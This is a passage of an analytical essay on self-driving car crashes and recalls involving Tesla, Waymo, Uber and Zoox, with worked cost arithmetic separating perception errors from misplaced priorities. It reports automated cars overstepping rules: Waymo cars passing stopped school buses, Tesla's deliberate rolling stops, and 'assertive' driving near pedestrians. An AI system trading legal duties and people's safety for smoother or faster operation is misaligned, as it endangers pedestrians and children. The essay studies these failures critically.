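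On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles. According to its second memo, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's software for detecting poor camera visibility and warning the driver failed in the crashes NHTSA reviewed. It did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

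The software was therefore wrong about both the road ahead and the quality of its own view. The second error matters more for the substitution test. A camera facing into the sun may not capture the car in front at all, so even a well-built system with the same sensors might have missed it. But such a system could have detected that its view was poor, and then slowed down or alerted the driver in time. On NHTSA's account, these look like competence failures, though less clearly than the bus crash, because an earlier warning only helps if the driver acts on it.

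Tesla started developing improved warning software on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know which cars had the update, and it was looking into six more recent incidents. The agency suspects that the true number of crashes is higher because of gaps in how Tesla labels its data.

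Some of the questions in NHTSA's July 2, 2026 letter to Tesla concern the company's priorities. The agency asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requested all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". It also asked what tradeoffs Tesla had observed when it changed the software to reduce false detections and needless braking. If Tesla knowingly accepted more missed hazards in return for a smoother ride, its priorities also contributed to the crashes, and some of those crashes may belong in the mixed category.

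Tesla's 24 answers to NHTSA were due on August 12. *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until September 23 to complete eight of them, including those on the radar document and on false detections. Tesla does not appear to have recalled the cars since then, nor does NHTSA appear to have closed the investigation. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, the agency can convene a panel to decide whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

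### The child in Santa Monica

A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026. The NTSB published a preliminary account that March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly in front of it and behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

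Waymo says its software performed well. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company wrote that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. By its model's estimate, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If Waymo is right, this was not a perception failure, because no camera or lidar on the car could have detected her through an SUV. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph and the braking, but its account gives no detection time or impact speed, and it has not yet named a probable cause.

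The comparison with a human driver doesn't address whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there. It probably rests on work that Waymo described in *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), which models how quickly an attentive driver responds once a crash is imminent.

A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. On Waymo's figures, the square of the car's speed in mph fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253 before the car reached the girl. At 15 mph, the square is only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached her. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds to a 100-metre block.

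The speed limit rose from 15 to 25 mph about 40 feet before the crash site. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding just before the limit rose. That is possible, but the NTSB doesn't give the car's speed in the 15 mph zone. A car accelerating gently goes from 15 to 17 mph in about 20 feet, which leaves just enough room for the braking that followed, so the car may have obeyed both limits. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic, points out that Waymo's cars keep to the limit in school zones while many human drivers do not. But California law also forbids driving faster than conditions make safe, so obeying the posted limit isn't a complete defence.

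NHTSA wrote in its opening memo, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), that it will examine whether the car showed "appropriate caution" around a school at drop-off time, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in such places. The result of the substitution test depends on what the software estimated before the child appeared. If it treated the drop-off queue like ordinary traffic and underestimated the chance that a child would run out, this was a competence failure. If its estimate was sound but its designers had set too high a threshold for slowing down, it was a value failure. If both the estimate and the threshold were sound, the collision was bad luck.

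Waymo maintains that the car behaved as expected, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). That makes a malfunction less likely, and the way the company designed its cars to drive near schools a more likely explanation. Because slowing down would have caused so little delay, the car's choice of speed looks more suspect than its perception. Neither Waymo nor the investigators appear to have published what the software estimated about the queue, so the case can't be classified yet.

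## Cars that saw the hazard and put the wrong thing first

Waymo has not published what its software estimated in Santa Monica, but it has explained in some detail why its cars drove past stopped school buses. In the autumn of 2025, the cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for a bus picking up or dropping off children, then passed it while its red lights were still flashing. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for those lights and remain stopped.

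In the Atlanta incident that led NHTSA to investigate, the car approached the right side of a school bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the extended stop arm. The car very likely detected the bus, because it steered neatly around it.

### A new forecast and an old rule

Waymo described the cause in a recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The company's software is designed to keep the cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", including city buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle and should drive on to get out of the way.

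Those features already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release of August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software began to treat a car stopped for a school bus as being in somebody's way.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 100 to blocking a priority vehicle and only 20 to driving past a stopped school bus. The car waits as long as the expected penalty for waiting stays below 20.

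| Software | Estimated chance of blocking a priority vehicle | Expected penalty for waiting | Penalty for passing the bus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | 5 percent | 5 | 20 | Waits |
| August release | 60 percent | 60 | 20 | Drives on |
| August release, priorities repaired | 60 percent | 60 | 1,000 | Waits |
| Priorities repaired, car certain it is blocking | 100 percent | 100 | 1,000 | Waits |

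Waymo fixed the software's priorities. According to its filing, the updated software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Restoring the earlier forecasts should also have kept the cars still, because the same priorities had not produced this behaviour before August. Since either fix would have been enough, the failure belongs in the mixed category, like the car with two small errors in the earlier example.

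That verdict assumes that the new forecasts were wrong, but Waymo never quite said they were. A school bus with its stop arm out is stopped for passengers, so a car waiting for it usually isn't holding it up. But the waiting car can be holding up a city bus behind it. In that situation, an accurate forecast would have changed nothing, and the decision to drive on was purely a value failure. Waymo did not publish how often each situation arose.

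Repairing the priorities also lasts longer. If Waymo had only restored the old forecasts, the cars would have waited only until a later update raised the estimate again. The bad ranking was already in the software before August, but the old forecasts didn't trigger it. Engineers could therefore have tested the new prediction method, found it more accurate overall, and still made the cars more dangerous by installing it.

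Waymo's own monitoring identified the first known event, on September 22. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On October 30 the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and all the affected cars had it by November 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions. Before deciding on a recall on December 2, its safety board also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

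The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during the usual student pickup and drop-off times. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

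### A wrong answer from Michigan

On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after every affected car had received the fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video evidence. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

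The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car drove by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car drove past, the car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

If the assistant had answered correctly, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, so this looks like a competence failure by the assistant. The recall could not have prevented it, because a rule that puts staying stopped ahead of everything else helps only if the software accepts that the bus's signals are active.

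The software's part in the decision is harder to judge. It had already stopped for the bus, so it must have put some weight on the possibility that the signals were active. Suppose it estimated a 90 percent chance, and suppose assistants answer this question wrongly 2 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

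(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.155

With the repaired penalty of 1,000, driving on would have an expected penalty of about 155, which is a lot to accept to save some seconds. A car using that penalty would have waited or asked again. The NTSB has not published how Waymo's software weighs an assistant's answer against its own sensors. If the answer overrides the sensors, the designers' decision to trust it that far also contributed. The board is still determining the probable cause of this incident and similar ones in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

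### Did the school bus fix work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns. The agency wrote that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the agency is keeping the total confidential.

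Waymo's known school bus violations include 19 in Austin and six that Atlanta's public schools recorded, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied to the query, in a response Bot Mutiny quotes, that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March.

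Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the cars also did most of their driving after it. The faulty software was in broad use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. About 50 weeks then passed before the query opened, perhaps 35 of them in term time, and Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled over the year. The cars therefore did about six times as much term-time driving after the fix as before it. If the rate of violations fell by 80 percent, slightly more than half of them would still have come after the fix.

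The estimate is less favourable to Waymo if the violations stopped in March, as the lack of citations might suggest. The later incidents would then have happened in about 16 school weeks, when weekly mileage was only somewhat higher than in the autumn, so the rate during those weeks couldn't have fallen by much more than half. Both figures are rough, partly because NHTSA may have counted incidents from before the faulty release.

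NHTSA will also look into what caused the later incidents. If the cars again drove on to clear the way for another vehicle, Waymo did not fully fix their priorities. Wrong answers from assistants or a failure to detect the lights would point to other problems. The query was still open in late November, when Waymo announced two more recalls.

One of those recalls also involves a car that should have stayed stopped. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. The software may have lost track of the officer, which would be a competence failure. Or it may have kept track of the officer but treated the instruction as lapsed, which would mean it gave too little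 priority to a police order. The software may have relied too little on something it could no longer detect, the opposite of the error in the Cruise bus crash. Waymo completed the update on November 6.

### A utility pole and a flooded road

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles. In its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision to occur:

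- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The software's "perception system assigned a low damage score to the object".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The crash looks more like the result of a mistaken belief than a value failure, even though the car apparently detected the pole and treated it as acceptable to hit. Waymo attributed the score to the perception system, and the score's likely purpose is to estimate how much damage a collision would do. The software needs such an estimate because a car has to drive over leaves and through drifting plastic bags but avoid concrete blocks. Engineers can check the estimate against what happens when cars hit poles. A car with excellent priorities would still hit a pole if its software predicted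 that the collision would do little damage.

Waymo did not define the score, though. If its engineers had assigned each type of object a score for how hard the car should try to avoid it, a low score for poles would be a wrong priority. Based on the filing's wording, a competence failure is more likely.

The remedy doesn't settle the question. Waymo updated how its software responds to poles and added hard road edges near them to its maps. A hard edge could keep a car away from a pole even if the damage score stayed as low as before. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the low score may have existed for up to two years while map edges and nearby objects kept the cars clear of poles.

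The flooding behavior that led Waymo to recall 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 is closer to a value failure. On April 20, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

The word "potentially" means a mistaken belief is still a possible explanation. Cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface of the water, so a shallow puddle can look much like a deep one. Suppose the car's penalty is 1,000 for driving into impassable water and 30 for stopping in the lane, where another car might hit it from behind. The car should then stop if the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 30 / 1,000, or 3 percent. The software's beliefs were at fault if it estimated 1 percent when a well-built system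 would have estimated 20, but its priorities were at fault if it estimated 20 percent and drove in anyway.

Waymo's statement that its cars might slow but not stop on "higher speed roadways" favours the explanation based on priorities. Water is no easier to drive through on a fast road, but stopping there is more dangerous, so the planner may have given too much weight to the risk of a rear-end collision. This is only suggestive, because the software might also judge depth less accurately at a distance, and a faster car has to judge it from further away.

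Waymo first kept its cars away from places and weather where they might encounter such a flood. NHTSA's recall summary listed the final remedy as still under development. The restriction reduces the danger without correcting either how the software estimates the water or how it decides whether to drive in, so we can't tell from it which was wrong.

Waymo responded in the same way to trouble on freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that its cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. The recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, and the interim remedy is to keep them off freeways.

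In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were forming a rolling roadblock, in which police cars drive slowly to hold back the traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. This may be another mixed case. The software may have mistaken the roadblock for ordinary slow traffic, but drivers shouldn't overtake slow traffic on the shoulder either. If the software recognized the shoulder, correct priorities would also have prevented the manoeuvre.

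### Rolling through stop signs

Tesla's rolling stops are much easier to classify because the company described the behaviour as intentional. In October 2020 it gave a limited group of drivers a version of FSD Beta, the test version of its driver-assistance software, that could roll through all-way stops. Its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists the conditions. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

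There is little sign that Tesla misjudged the danger. A car moving at 5.6 mph covers 2.5 metres per second and, with the hard braking of the earlier example, would stop within about 1.2 metres. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function. A car could still have driven through in front of a cyclist it had failed to detect, but that would have been a separate failure of perception.

More accurate perception would not have made these cars stop, because they rolled through only when the software detected nobody nearby, and it was usually right. They would have stopped only if Tesla had put the legal duty to stop ahead of saving time. This is a value failure by the standard of traffic law, although it apparently harmed nobody. The cars were working properly by Tesla's own standard, and presumably by that of the drivers who had enabled the function.

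Tesla turned off the "rolling stop" function in 53,822 cars. It described the recall as proactive in its customer notice, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*. According to the filing, Tesla met with NHTSA about the function on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided on the recall on January 20.

### Crossing the line at intersections

On August 26, 2025, a car operated by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By early December, Zoox had found 62 cases in which its cars had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection. None led to a collision. Zoox recalled 332 vehicles that month. In its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), it attributed the crossings to software errors in labelling double-parked vehicles, route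 changes without warning, and "poorly executed attempts" by some cars to keep out of the way of cross traffic.

Mislabelling a vehicle is a competence failure. A car that mistakes a queue at a red light for double-parked vehicles will pull out to pass it, but with the right label it would wait. Failures after a routing change are harder to classify. If a new route arrived too late for the car to turn safely, the car should have missed the turn and gone round the block. Turning anyway could reflect either a bad forecast or too strong a preference for staying on the route.

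Keeping an intersection clear for cross traffic is sensible and often a legal duty for drivers. By Zoox's description, its cars handled the manoeuvre badly, so most of these cases look like competence failures. But a TechCrunch story in the AI Incident Database gives an example that depends more on priorities, in which a Zoox car might stop in a crosswalk at a red light to avoid blocking the intersection. This keeps the way clear for drivers on the cross street but makes pedestrians walk around the car. A Zoox spokesperson said that some of the manoeuvres were common among human drivers but did not meet the company's standards.

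Zoox's first update, on November 7, dealt with only some of the 62 cases, and a second followed on December 19. The cases had several causes, which may be why one update wasn't enough. Zoox didn't publish how many cases had each cause, so the recall as a whole can't go in a single category.

### Assertive on purpose

Companies also change their cars' priorities deliberately, without any recall. In December 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". The cars used to wait for everyone else at four-way stops, and one regular rider had spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the change was "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco, because cars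 that are too passive disrupt traffic.

People in the city noticed how the Waymo cars were driving. A driver watched two of them change lanes together in a tunnel. Another went through a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes seconds later without signalling. Marc Schreiber was in a crosswalk and had just cleared the front of a Waymo car when it started to accelerate.

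This is a value tradeoff, in which the company accepts a little more risk or discomfort for some people in return for less delay for others. These choices are far more ordinary than deciding between victims in an unavoidable crash, but each one implies a judgment about how much delay safety is worth. Suppose that moving off as soon as a pedestrian has cleared the car's front saves three seconds but adds a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the pedestrian, who might turn back. The planner should do it only if hitting a pedestrian is less bad than three million seconds of delay, or about 35 days. Most people would say it is much worse. If the added chance is one in a billion, the threshold rises to about 95 years of delay, and moving off looks more reasonable.

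Schreiber could not have told from the crosswalk which of those chances was closer to the truth. If Waymo had estimated one in a billion when the true chance was one in a million, it would have been wrong about the risk, even though it had changed the setting to make its cars more assertive. A company can openly choose a tradeoff and still get it wrong through incompetence.

Some of the rule-breaking may not be part of the tradeoff. In September 2025, police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo car that had made a U-turn at a sign prohibiting it. The car may have missed the sign, or detected it and given it too little weight. Ludwick wouldn't discuss specific incidents. Bindley said in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that, according to Waymo, the company had deliberately made the cars more assertive but hadn't intended them to bend the rules. Riders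 and pedestrians had also reported rolling stops, though Waymo says its cars are supposed to stop completely.

Other rule-breaking is deliberate because the rules conflict. Ludwick's example is a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line. Drivers shouldn't cross the line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and Waymo's cars now go around the truck as a human driver would. Better perception can help the car cross safely, but doesn't settle which rule it should break. The features behind the school bus failures also kept cars from getting in the way, although Waymo hasn't linked them to its push for assertiveness.

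The company's safety figures partly support its choice. In late 2025, it reported that its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, and Rivers cites a September 2026 figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes. If the two figures measure the same thing, Waymo's record did not get worse as its cars became more assertive. But the fleet, the cities and much of the software changed over the same period, so we can't isolate the effect of assertiveness. The figures also leave out near misses and people like Schreiber, whom the car startled but did not touch.

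## When a braking threshold mixes perception error with a value choice

Waymo announced that it was making its cars more assertive, but companies make a similar tradeoff less visibly when they decide how likely an obstacle must be before a car brakes for it. A car that brakes at every faint sign of an obstacle will stop for steam and plastic bags and may be rear-ended, while one that waits until it is almost certain will sometimes hit a person.

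### The braking rule

Let p be the probability, according to the software, that an obstacle is real. C_false is the cost of a needless stop, and C_miss is the cost of driving into a real obstacle. Assume for simplicity that braking for a real obstacle always avoids the collision and costs nothing. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The car should brake when driving on costs more, which works out as

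p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose C_miss is 1,000. If C_false is 1, the threshold is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. If C_false is 50, it is 50 / 1,050, or about 4.8 percent. If the software puts the probability of an obstacle at 2 percent, driving on has an expected loss of 20. The expected loss from braking is about 1 when C_false is 1, so the car brakes, but 49 when C_false is 50, so the car drives on.

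If the obstacle is real and the second car hits it, the cause may be a false belief rather than wrong values, even though both cars had the same estimate. C_false, the penalty for a needless stop, usually depends on a belief about how much harm such stops do. Suppose the designers give a rear-end collision a penalty of 1,000 and think that one needless stop in 20 causes one, so they set C_false at 50. If the true figure is one in 1,000, C_false should have been 1, and the designers were wrong about traffic rather than about what matters. If they knew that needless stops were nearly harmless and chose 50 because passengers disliked the stops, their priorities were wrong.

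The 2 percent estimate could also be wrong. If a well-built system with the same sensors would have estimated 30 percent, correcting either the estimate or the threshold would have made the car brake, so the case belongs in the mixed category.

Companies have a strong incentive to raise the threshold because passengers notice every needless stop. When the software accurately estimates a 2 percent chance of a real obstacle, 49 out of 50 stops are needless. Better perception would reduce both needless stops and missed obstacles, since a car that could pick out the one real obstacle wouldn't need to stop in the other 49 cases.

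The confidence cutoff in the perception software can also act as a braking threshold. If the cutoff is 5 percent, the planner never receives an object detected with 2 percent confidence. The log would show a missed detection, although an engineer may have chosen the cutoff to reduce false alarms.

### What happened in Tempe

False alarms also motivated one of the design choices behind the best-documented crash of an automated car. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system was travelling at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona, with one human operator aboard. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's final investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

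| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Forecast | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | None |
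| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. It had already been slowing a little, but only for a planned right turn.

The software detected Herzberg in good time but never forecast that she would cross. Whenever her label changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no known movement. When it kept a label long enough to make a forecast, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow the lane. It was also not programmed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it could forecast such a crossing from a person's movement only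 if it continually classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Accurate perception and prediction alone would have prevented the crash. Uber later simulated it with software from September 2018, which identified her as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. That software also had other changes, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of better perception and prediction. But stopping within 88 metres from that speed requires a deceleration of only about 2.3 metres per second squared, less than the gentle braking in the earlier example, so the original planner could have stopped in time without any change to its emergency rules.

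Those rules took effect 1.2 seconds before impact. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this "action suppression" because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. If the hazard remained after that second, the car would brake up to its limit only if that could avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it would slow gradually.

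Correcting only the priorities, with the same late forecast, would probably have reduced the harm without preventing the collision. The car had about 22 metres left, and the software limited how fast braking could build up, so braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 35 mph. The faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash would have reduced it to about 23 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

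Uber's designers could defend the one-second delay by saying they relied on the operator. If they expected her to catch 99 of every 100 real hazards, the expected harm from the software failing to brake would fall from 1,000 to 10. With a C_false of 1, the threshold would then rise from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. In that case, their mistake was overestimating how attentive the operator would be.

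That defence doesn't cover the software's rule against braking hard when a collision was unavoidable. False alarms don't fully explain the rule either, because after the same delay the software would brake hard if it could avoid the collision. The rule gave almost no weight to the difference between hitting someone at 39 mph and hitting them at 23 mph, which is a value failure. The software's part in the crash was mainly a competence failure, and a value failure then removed the last chance to reduce the severity of the impact.

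The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. With the Volvo system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The substitution test doesn't apply to a backup that is switched off, since it has no beliefs or priorities to correct. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and left the Volvo system on.

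The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash. Either correct beliefs about the road or correct priorities would have been enough to prevent it, since with the right priorities she would have been watching the road. The board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

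Uber had made such a lapse more likely. About five months earlier, it had gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely reviewed the video from its in-car cameras. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It trained operators to expect jaywalkers, whom they routinely encountered, so the company knew about a hazard that its software did not account for. The software's forecasts were wrong, but Uber chose how much risk to accept when it tested the software on public roads in that condition.

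The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The wrong forecasts appear in the board's findings but not in its statement of probable cause. Anyone counting crashes by probable cause would therefore attribute this one to human inattention, although better forecasts would have prevented it.

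### Uncertainty that the planner didn't use

Herzberg's changing label was a sign that the software had not identified her. A planner could have slowed the car in response to the changes, but this one treated each new label as settled. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, found a similar weakness in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI. They estimated that in simulated highway traffic it had a crash or a very near miss about once every 1,250 miles.

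Many of the failures happened in direct sun or heavy rain, which initially suggested that poor perception was the main cause, but at least one crash also involved how the planner handled uncertainty. In that crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported that it was very uncertain about the position of the car ahead. The planner used the average of the possible positions, which had moved well forward, and accelerated into the other car. Norden and colleagues concluded that neither component had failed catastrophically and that testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. Their simulator had no radar, so a real car with radar might have avoided some of these crashes.

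Suppose the car ahead is equally likely to be 20 or 60 metres away, and a safe gap is 30 metres. The average is 40 metres, so a planner that uses only the average will keep its speed and have a 50 percent chance of being too close. Its beliefs are reasonable given that its camera was blinded. Its priorities may be reasonable too, since it would have slowed for a car that was definitely 20 metres away. This was a competence failure, because the planner didn't find the best action given those beliefs and priorities. From outside, though, it would look like recklessness.

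### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Watching a car for longer doesn't solve this problem. In terms of odds, the car should brake when p / (1 − p) exceeds C_false / C_miss. Suppose Car A has the right costs, with C_false at 1 and C_miss at 1,000, but its perception software underestimates the odds of an obstacle by a factor of 50. Car B estimates the odds correctly, but its designers have set C_false at 50 instead of 1.

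| True probability of an obstacle | Car A's estimate (brakes above 0.1%) | Car B's estimate (brakes above 4.8%) | What both cars do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04% | 2% | Drive on |
| 4% | 0.08% | 4% | Drive on |
| 6% | 0.13% | 6% | Brake |
| 20% | 0.50% | 20% | Brake |

The two cars behave identically at every probability, so no number of test drives could reveal that Car A needs better perception and Car B needs different priorities.

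Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They asked whether an AI system could learn what people want by watching what they do. They described a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes any biases or false beliefs. They showed that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. They proved this simply by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

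Suppose a car always stops for pedestrians. It may value their safety and plan well, or it may value hitting them and plan so badly that it always picks the worst action by its own standard. It may also value nothing and follow a fixed list of responses. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation.

The second and third explanations seem absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule them out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner turns the sensible explanation into its opposite and adds very little to the program. The fixed list is about as simple as any explanation can be, since every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour. An observer therefore needs assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts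 as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them.

Investigators of a car crash are in a better position, because engineers built the planner and can examine it. Logs from the Tempe crash showed that until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had not forecast a collision it couldn't steer around. Investigators needed Uber's account of the design to learn why the software then delayed braking for a second. From video alone, which shows the car barely slowing for a woman in its lane, they might have concluded that the software gave no weight to pedestrians.

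Engineers can also check the car's logged estimates of whether an obstacle is real against what happened, as they can with forecasts of other drivers. If objects given a 0.04 percent chance of being real turn out to be real 2 percent of the time, the car is like Car A. If the estimates are accurate and the car still drives on, the engineers should examine the costs it assigns to outcomes. Waymo never defined the "damage score" its software gave the utility pole, which matters because the score could reflect either an estimate or a cost.

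### End-to-end driving models

These checks are harder with end-to-end driving models, which engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a path. Such a model may not contain an explicit number for the chance of an obstacle or for how bad a needless stop would be. If it learns from recordings of human driving with few emergency stops, it may brake late because it doesn't recognize emergencies or because it has learned to avoid hard braking, even if nobody chose either result.

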